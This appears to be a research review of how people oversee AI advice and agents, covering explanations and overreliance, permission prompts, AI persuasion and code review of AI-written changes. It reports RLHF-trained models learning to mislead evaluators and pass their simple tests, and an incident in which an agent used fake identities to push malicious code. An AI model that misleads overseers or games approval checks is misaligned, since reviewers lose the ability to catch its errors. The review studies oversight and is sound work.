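An explanation should help people catch a bad recommendation by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 recruits. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The items were chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation, and the main comparison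 group also saw how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument.

When judging beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the extra correct answers and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. In signal detection terms, explanations seem to have lowered people's threshold for accepting recommendations rather than improved their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

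The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews themselves. Participants also found out after each item whether they had been right, so they could learn to distrust the AI. Few users of an AI agent get such prompt and complete feedback.

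Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's recommendation against the benefit of being right. On this view, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often.

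A written list of the same steps ("left, left, up") was no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because following it was tedious. Fifteen people saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Bansal's and Vasconcelos's results are compatible, because anyone could check the maze explanation by looking at it. A path to the wrong exit had to cross a wall. By contrast, an agent's written reason for deleting old orders can be clear, relevant and well argued without showing whether anybody still needs the orders.

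Later experiments suggest the task matters as well. The first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence held steady after the answer and rose after the explanation.

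In a second study with similar puzzles, the AI was wrong on four items in ten. People who read a language model's explanation found the right answer on 16% of those items, while people who saw the AI's probability for each option found it on 37.5%. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

On law school admission questions, however, a language model's explanations helped a lot. People who read them followed 89% of the AI's right predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the prediction. This conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' result on the same kind of question, possibly because the newer explanations, from ChatGPT-5, were easier to compare with the text of the question. Even people with the best kind of help failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

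In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly couldn't check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw eight problems. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how well each group told wrong answers from right ones.

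| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| An argument that it was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning were as accurate overall (60.4%) as people who saw arguments for and against its answer. They also had a slightly higher d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved that ability. People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters more at an approval gate. But each group judged only about 100 wrong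 answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% could be chance.

The one-sided argument was the most popular kind of explanation. People rated it helpful 83% of the time, but they accepted more wrong answers with it than with anything else. A company that chose explanations based on user preference could easily choose the worst one for catching mistakes.

Citations can also give false reassurance, because a passage about the right disease can seem to support a conclusion that it doesn't establish. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did.

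This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, clickable sources made people less reliant on wrong answers. The two findings can both be true if readers trust an answer less when they notice that its source doesn't support it, and more when they don't notice.

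### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, a scoring model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards convincing wrong answers as well as right ones.

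Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with two small models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. For the first task, 35 evaluators had the text and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

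| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a scoring model built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a scoring model built from general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. After training, evaluators rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers in the reading task, which is worse than tossing a coin. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

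Training had made the models' errors harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five. Wen and colleagues had observed that students relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest ones, and it learned to pass the kind of check that people made.

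Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code, and in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they argue that faults in the set-up probably inflated the effect. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of texts that averaged about 5,000, and the scoring model received none of the text. When they used GPT-4o to assess the shortened texts, it classified 86% to 88% as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When that information is missing, the model can improve its score only by making its answers sound correct. The training also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

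A later experiment repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and its scorer the full text. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the same model but the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the text from the scoring model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents.

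The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. The measurements of human judgement still hold, because the evaluators had the text and accepted more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. They showed that better training leaves fewer wrong answers, but not whether the remaining ones are easier to spot. The original result is best read as showing that a model's mistakes can become more convincing when it is trained to satisfy a judge who can't check the facts.

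Research on other models suggests the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Neither finding shows how often people accept a newer model's wrong answers, so neither updates Wen and colleagues' figures.

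Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led to misleading models in real products. They distinguish this from training on the ratings of paid annotators, which is what they studied. Clicks on an agent's permission prompts are users' reactions, so they are the type of feedback that has already led to misleading models.

### When people refuse good advice

People also reject advice they should take. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of this "algorithmic aversion" as well as automation bias. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions (36%) where CORA could have corrected them. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time.

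Participants in Cohen and colleagues' first study had even more to gain from copying the AI. They knew it had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy stayed near 50% after they saw its answers. Confidence partly explains this, as the odds that a participant would switch to the AI's answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale.

Doctors in trials have similarly failed to make full use of AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors and found that those given a language model did not perform significantly better than those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave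 its opinion before or after theirs. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right and on how people respond to it. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the change in accuracy is:

gain = AI accuracy × share the person gets wrong alone × share of good advice adopted

loss = (1 − AI accuracy) × share the person gets right alone × share of right answers abandoned

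In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors were right 70.8% of the time on their own. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer 35% of the time. At those rates, advice improves accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right only half the time, the same behaviour would lower the doctors' accuracy by about three percentage points. Doctors abandoned far more of their right answers when CORA's wrong answer looked well supported by its citations, so the break-even point would rise to about 67% if every answer looked that way. People might become more sceptical of a worse system, though, as some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did after seeing the AI fail.

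This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for an approval gate, where approving a wrong command may lose a database and refusing a sound one may only delay a programmer by a minute. Reviewers at a gate also often haven't settled on an answer of their own, whereas the doctors had committed to one before they saw CORA's choice. That may be one reason the doctors rejected so much good advice. By comparison, people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment refused only 6% of the required ones.

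## Does the wording of a proposal change whether it is approved?

An agent that proposes clearing out a shop's old orders could describe the same command as "remove unused records" or "permanently delete every order from before 2019". If more people approve the first version, the unsafe approval rate depends partly on how the agent words its proposals. An agent could then get more wrong actions approved without proposing more of them.

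A fair test keeps the action and the facts the same and changes only the presentation. None of the approval experiments compared earlier tested the agent's request this way. Yan used the same action descriptions in all three groups. Hossain and colleagues changed which facts reviewers saw and how the screen arranged them, but not how the agent argued for approval. The most useful evidence comes from code review, consent forms and experiments on persuasion.

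### Who the work seems to come from

Code-review pages usually show who wrote a change. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what reviewers think of the code. They had 447 Microsoft software engineers review the same four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly paired the code with four invented authors, two with the title "Principal Engineer" and two with the junior title "Level 1 Engineer". A sentence beside each change stated whether the author had used AI.

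Participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the researchers combined these ratings into a standardised score. The same code scored 0.148 higher under a principal engineer's name, but the AI label had no detectable effect.

The engineers rated the code but didn't have to accept or reject it. The closest they came to a decision was saying whether they would recommend the author for a job, and the author's seniority didn't affect their answers. They rated junior authors' code lower, but seniority didn't affect how many comments they made on the code.

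If the label lowered a reviewer's approval threshold by the same 0.148 standard deviations, a reviewer who approves 40% of unsafe proposals would approve about 46%, and one who approves 86% would approve about 89%. This is only an illustration, because ratings of code may vary much more or less than impressions of an agent's proposals.

The survey may have exaggerated the effect, since engineers had to state the author's level just before they rated the code. But only 48% of their answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think many engineers based their answer on the skill they saw in the code. If many had instead overlooked the title, its effect on those who noticed it would be larger than the average effect.

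Butler and colleagues cite a study of GitHub by Terrell and colleagues, who found that women's pull requests were accepted more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible, and less often when it was. The requests in the two situations may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that information about an author can affect approval decisions as well as ratings.

The AI label's lack of effect may not carry over to agents. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the label described a human author who had used AI as a tool. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as the work of a machine alone.

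Outside programming, an AI label doesn't seem to make people much more sceptical. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert.

People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in Tomaino's (2026) *From People to Prompts*, an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were chatting with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Users may likewise see little point in disputing an agent's explanation, although they can press "deny" without arguing.

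### Framing, defaults and urgency

People can choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain one. Only 22% chose it when the options were described by how many people would die, with the certain option worded as 400 deaths. Later replications found the same effect, but smaller.

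The result suggests that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure an equivalent gain. They might therefore approve a risky command more often when told "without this command, today's work will be lost" than when told that the command will save the same work.

Defaults can also affect what people agree to. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors. About 82% agreed when being a donor was the default, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. At an approval gate, the default might be the button that the Enter key presses, or what happens if nobody answers. The nearest evidence involving an agent is the pre-ticked box in Tang and colleagues' study, but that default was on a website the agent visited, not in a request for approval.

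Polite or reassuring wording can reduce consent. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a real consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording lowered the consent rate, as did buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary. People agreed more often when the request looked like an ordinary software licence. Hossain and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people accept familiar-looking requests without much thought. This suggests that whether people approve an agent's request could depend more on how closely it resembles the previous 50 prompts than on how friendly it sounds.

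A reassuring name may also make people more likely to approve a dangerous command, as perhaps happened with "npm run analyze" in the scalex.dev game. The game didn't include the same script under a more alarming name, so its results can't show how many approvals were due to the wording.

Claims of urgency differ from real time pressure because an agent can describe a deadline that doesn't exist. Such a claim could make a user check less carefully, which would lower d′. It could also make refusal seem to have worse consequences, which would shift the threshold towards approval.

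Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested a loss frame, a preselected button, a claim of urgency or a reassuring description. The older studies give good reason to expect such effects in agent prompts, but they can't show how large the effects would be, because their participants were choosing a policy, a donor status or whether to share data, not judging whether a command was safe.

### How persuasive an AI's arguments can be

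An agent can also argue for its proposal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

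The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

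Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion by having language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made its case for a conspiracy much weaker, so the developer's instructions offered more protection than the audience's judgement. If an agent's arguments work the same way, they would raise approval of both wrong and sound actions without helping reviewers tell the two apart.

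Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing this. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Some of this gap may be because people encountered less argument from the covert chatbot, which had to wait for the subject to come up.

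Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. This is less reassuring at an approval gate, where the user must respond before the agent can act, though they don't have to read its argument for the action.

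### From opinions and donations to approvals

An AI's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that short conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, or across eight persuasion strategies, though with so few data points they could have missed a moderate relationship.

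Giving people information about the issue worked especially well at changing opinions but was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. All eight raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. If approvals behave like signatures, the choice of argument may matter less than whether the agent argues for its proposal at all. The wording that best changes opinions also may not be the wording most likely to get a command approved.

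In another experiment, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) found in *What Would Jeeves Do?* that a conversation with an AI assistant changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A user could similarly approve a deletion on an agent's advice without better understanding what the command does.

Choosing a product is closer to approving an action than forming an opinion is. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the assistant tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. This shows that an AI can steer a decision, but because a sponsored book isn't necessarily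 a bad choice, it doesn't show that an AI can make people accept something they should refuse.

Questions about policy or small donations also have no correct answer, while a permission prompt often has one that the user can check. People might resist a persuasive agent more when they can look at the files it wants to delete. They also have much more to lose than a £1 bonus.

The persuasion experiments also gave the AI far more time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report a median conversation of 14 minutes on policy questions, whereas the median decision with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt took about 16 seconds. An argument can't influence a user who approves without reading it, so persuasive wording is a greater danger to reviewers who read the explanation but don't check it.

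Other differences suggest the opposite. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An agent's user has usually asked for the task and wants it finished, so the agent may need only to overcome a moment's hesitation. The effects of persuasion also fade, but software can run an approved command immediately, before they do. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' follow-up, the AI's effect on opinions took several months to fall from 12.9 points to 1.9.

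If open persuasion moved the approval threshold by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as Velez and colleagues found that it moved attitudes, approvals of overreach in Yan's experiment would rise from 40% to about 55%, and approvals of required actions from 94% to about 97%. The covert effect, 0.034 standard deviations, would raise approvals of overreach only to about 42%. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how a moderate change in attitude could add many more mistaken approvals than useful ones.

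Warning people about persuasion may reduce its effect, though the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. However, that result is compatible with a drop of up to about six points, so the two studies may not disagree.

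The models in these experiments were mostly following instructions to persuade, which an ordinary agent wouldn't have. However, the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a test in which an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Should reviewers rely on the agent's description?

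Hossain and colleagues propose that the evidence a reviewer sees should never depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Even an honest agent's account can mislead. An agent that has mistaken current orders for obsolete ones will probably call them obsolete in its request. Hidden instructions in a document that redirect an agent can shape its explanation as well as its action. A fluent explanation may make the reviewer more likely to approve the error, since explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations.

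Designers of permission systems often share this distrust. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems, 15 of which state what they are meant to defend against. Most of those 15 treat the agent as the adversary because it may make things up or follow an attacker's instructions, not because they assume malice. Users who have only the agent's words to go on are in a weaker position than these systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see.

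Adding the exact details of an action to its description helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues showed the tool's actual inputs alongside a short description, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 43%, while approvals of sound requests barely changed, from 92% to 90%. Only 20 people saw each version of the screen, so chance could explain the improvement. The median decision time also rose from 16 to 23 seconds. Exact details of the next step also can't reveal a violation that builds up over several steps.

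Hiding the agent's explanation altogether would have drawbacks. A shell command may mean nothing to a user who doesn't program, and the command alone doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. The explanation can also expose a mistake. If the agent says a command clears temporary files but it deletes a folder of invoices, an attentive user can spot the mismatch. The agent may also admit that it isn't sure whether anyone still needs the data, which is useful even if the admission is incomplete.

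A narrower rule would keep these benefits. Reviewers could rely on the agent's explanation for the purpose of an action, but not for what the action will do. The software that holds the command for approval can show the exact command and its target, and a display built from recorded events can show where the files came from. Reviewers can then compare the agent's explanation with information the agent didn't write.

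Even with accurate records, an employee can't always judge whether to approve a command. The software can show that a command will delete 12,000 orders that nobody has opened for a year, but not whether the shop will need them for a tax inspection. An employee who doesn't know has to ask someone other than the agent.

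## How often do code reviewers accept wrong AI-written changes?

A pull request gives a reviewer more information than most permission prompts do. A programmer or an agent edits a separate copy of a program's code, then opens a pull request that shows every line added or removed. Automated tests usually run on the new version. A reviewer can read the code, run it, ask for changes, and approve or reject the request. After approval, someone merges the change into the main version.

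Reviewers still let wrong changes through, but nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary projects. That would require knowing which proposals were wrong, including those whose faults nobody ever found. Experimenters avoid this problem by using code with known mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with their hidden defects. Researchers who study real projects can only look for signs of a mistake, such as a later repair.

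### Complex code and AI labels

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers review a code change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The code was either simple or complex, and a label credited the revision to either a person or an AI. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no clear effect.

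Complexity could increase wrong acceptances in two ways. It can hide mistakes, which lowers d′, or it can make reviewers more willing to accept any suggested revision, which shifts their threshold. Singh and colleagues had expected reviewers of complex code to rely more on ready-made suggestions, but a rise in wrong acceptances fits either explanation. If hidden mistakes are the main cause, smaller and simpler changes would help more than telling reviewers to be stricter.

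The label's weak influence agrees with the Microsoft experiment, in which an AI label didn't change engineers' ratings of code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a laboratory study in which 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Knowing where the code came from led them to put more effort into some kinds of checking and improved some of their results. But the students had to repair the code themselves, which may have made its origin seem more important to them than it does to a reviewer who only accepts or rejects a revision.

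In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that each passage had one for some participants but not for others.

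Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It did not change how far their eyes jumped between points. Short jumps usually indicate close reading and long ones indicate skipping, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants, however, said they had reviewed it more carefully.

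The gap between what people said and what they did may be smaller than this suggests. Someone can think harder about a line by looking at it for longer, without changing how far their eyes move. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time reading the prompt in the label, which 14 of them used to work out what the code was supposed to do. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure who found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time would have prevented any mistaken approvals.

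### What four maintainers refused

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of more demanding reviewers. It recruited four maintainers from three open-source Python projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real reported problems.

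In METR's study, project maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

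Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Careful reviewers can find real faults that automated tests miss, but a count of their rejections also includes changes rejected for style.

The study can't show how often maintainers wrongly approved changes, because METR judged the changes by the maintainers' decisions. If a maintainer accepted a change with a hidden fault, METR counted it as good. The maintainers also refused some human-written changes, which shows that their decisions are an uncertain standard. Some of these changes may have had faults that earlier reviewers missed. But on average the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the refusals were probably over details.

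The study's more direct evidence comes from 27 of the reported problems, for which the maintainers also reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests. METR found only one problem where a maintainer would accept a change that the tests had rejected, and treats this as an error by the tests. If the tests were instead right, and all of the human-written changes were sound, the maintainers would have an unsafe approval rate of about 4%, a legitimate approval rate of 68% and a d′ of about 2.3. They would also lean towards refusing, with a criterion of about −0.7, whereas people who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt leaned towards approving. But 27 problems are a small sample, and changes that fail tests are probably easier to recognise as wrong than faulty changes that pass.

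The maintainers also had reasons to be strict. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and rejecting a change didn't delay anyone's work. The models had only one attempt at each problem, though a human programmer can usually revise a change after feedback. The newest of the five models is from 2025, so maintainers would probably accept more changes from current agents.

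### Merges without human review

Many changes in ordinary projects get far less attention. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed public GitHub projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that, on a per-project basis, 34.5% of merged agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones. These merges can't all be counted as mistaken approvals, because most of the changes may have been sound, and whoever merged them may have read them without leaving a comment.

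Other agents now do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. Among those with a recorded review, agents were the only reviewers of 57.6% of the agent-written requests and 52.9% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

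Researchers disagree about whether human review of agents' work is becoming more or less common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. That human-written rate is lower than in the per-project figures, presumably because pooling merges gives more weight to busy projects, which review more. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their finding with the habituation reported by Yu and colleagues, who found that the approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth.

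Both findings could be true. A project may start requiring review of every change while its reviewers become more willing to approve. An increase in reviews would then be weak evidence that fewer wrong changes get through.

The comparison between agents and people also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who gave the agent the task. The equivalent share for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For catching mistakes, the developer is somewhere between the two, because they didn't write the code but may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake.

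### Why merge rates are a poor measure of leniency

Merge rates vary greatly between projects, so a higher overall merge rate for agent-written requests doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers go easier on agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares changes to the files that programmers use to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human-written requests and 87.4% of agent-written ones that didn't disclose the agent's role. Within the same project, however, the undisclosed agent work had a merge rate four points lower than human work. Agents had evidently sent more of their requests to projects that merge nearly everything.

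Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, found a similar pattern in 1,262 changes that coding agents proposed to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the changes that had reached a decision. The merge rate was higher for agents with a stronger track record in the project, ranging from about a third to 70%. It was also higher in projects with a stronger record of merging other agent-written changes, ranging from 33% to 84%. Merged changes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they touched, but little else about the changes distinguished accepted ones from rejected ones.

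Relying on a track record is sensible if past success predicts future success. But a reviewer who does so may accept a wrong change from an agent with a good record when they would have questioned the same change from a newcomer.

The type of task can also affect merge rates. If a project gives routine updates to agents and difficult redesigns to people, it will probably merge more of the agents' work even if its reviewers apply the same standard to both. Comparing pull requests within a project doesn't remove this problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that studies disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

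Qi and colleagues report that projects merged 95% of approved agent-written requests and 96% of approved human-written ones, so who wrote a request made almost no difference to whether it was merged after approval. The figures don't show whether the approvals were right, but they suggest that a wrong change, once approved, will usually be merged into the program's main version.

### Faults that appeared after merging

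Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to merged changes. They studied popular open-source projects from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed each merged pull request for 30 days. They selected later fixes that edited the same files, then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to identify which fixes repaired the earlier change. Of 4,505 agent-written changes, 203 (4.5%) had such a repair.

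The comparison between agents and people covers a shorter period, for which data on both were available. Verified repairs followed 3.7% of agent-written changes and 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, about one extra repair for every 75 merges.

The 4.5% probably understates how many merged changes were faulty, because it leaves out faults that nobody found within 30 days and repairs made without a pull request. But a reviewer may be right to merge a useful change with a minor fault and fix it later. The comparison with people has another weakness, because the agent that made the original change also opened about 70% of the repairs to agents' work. Projects that use agents heavily may repair more of their faults through pull requests because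 asking an agent for one takes little effort.

The unsafe approval rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers accept, so even an exact count of faulty merges isn't enough to calculate it. We also need to know how many rejected proposals were wrong. Suppose a project receives 1,000 proposals and merges 800, of which 36 (4.5%) turn out to be wrong. If 4 of the 200 rejected proposals were also wrong, the project accepted 36 of 40 wrong proposals, or 90%. If 164 of them were wrong, it accepted 36 of 200, or 18%.

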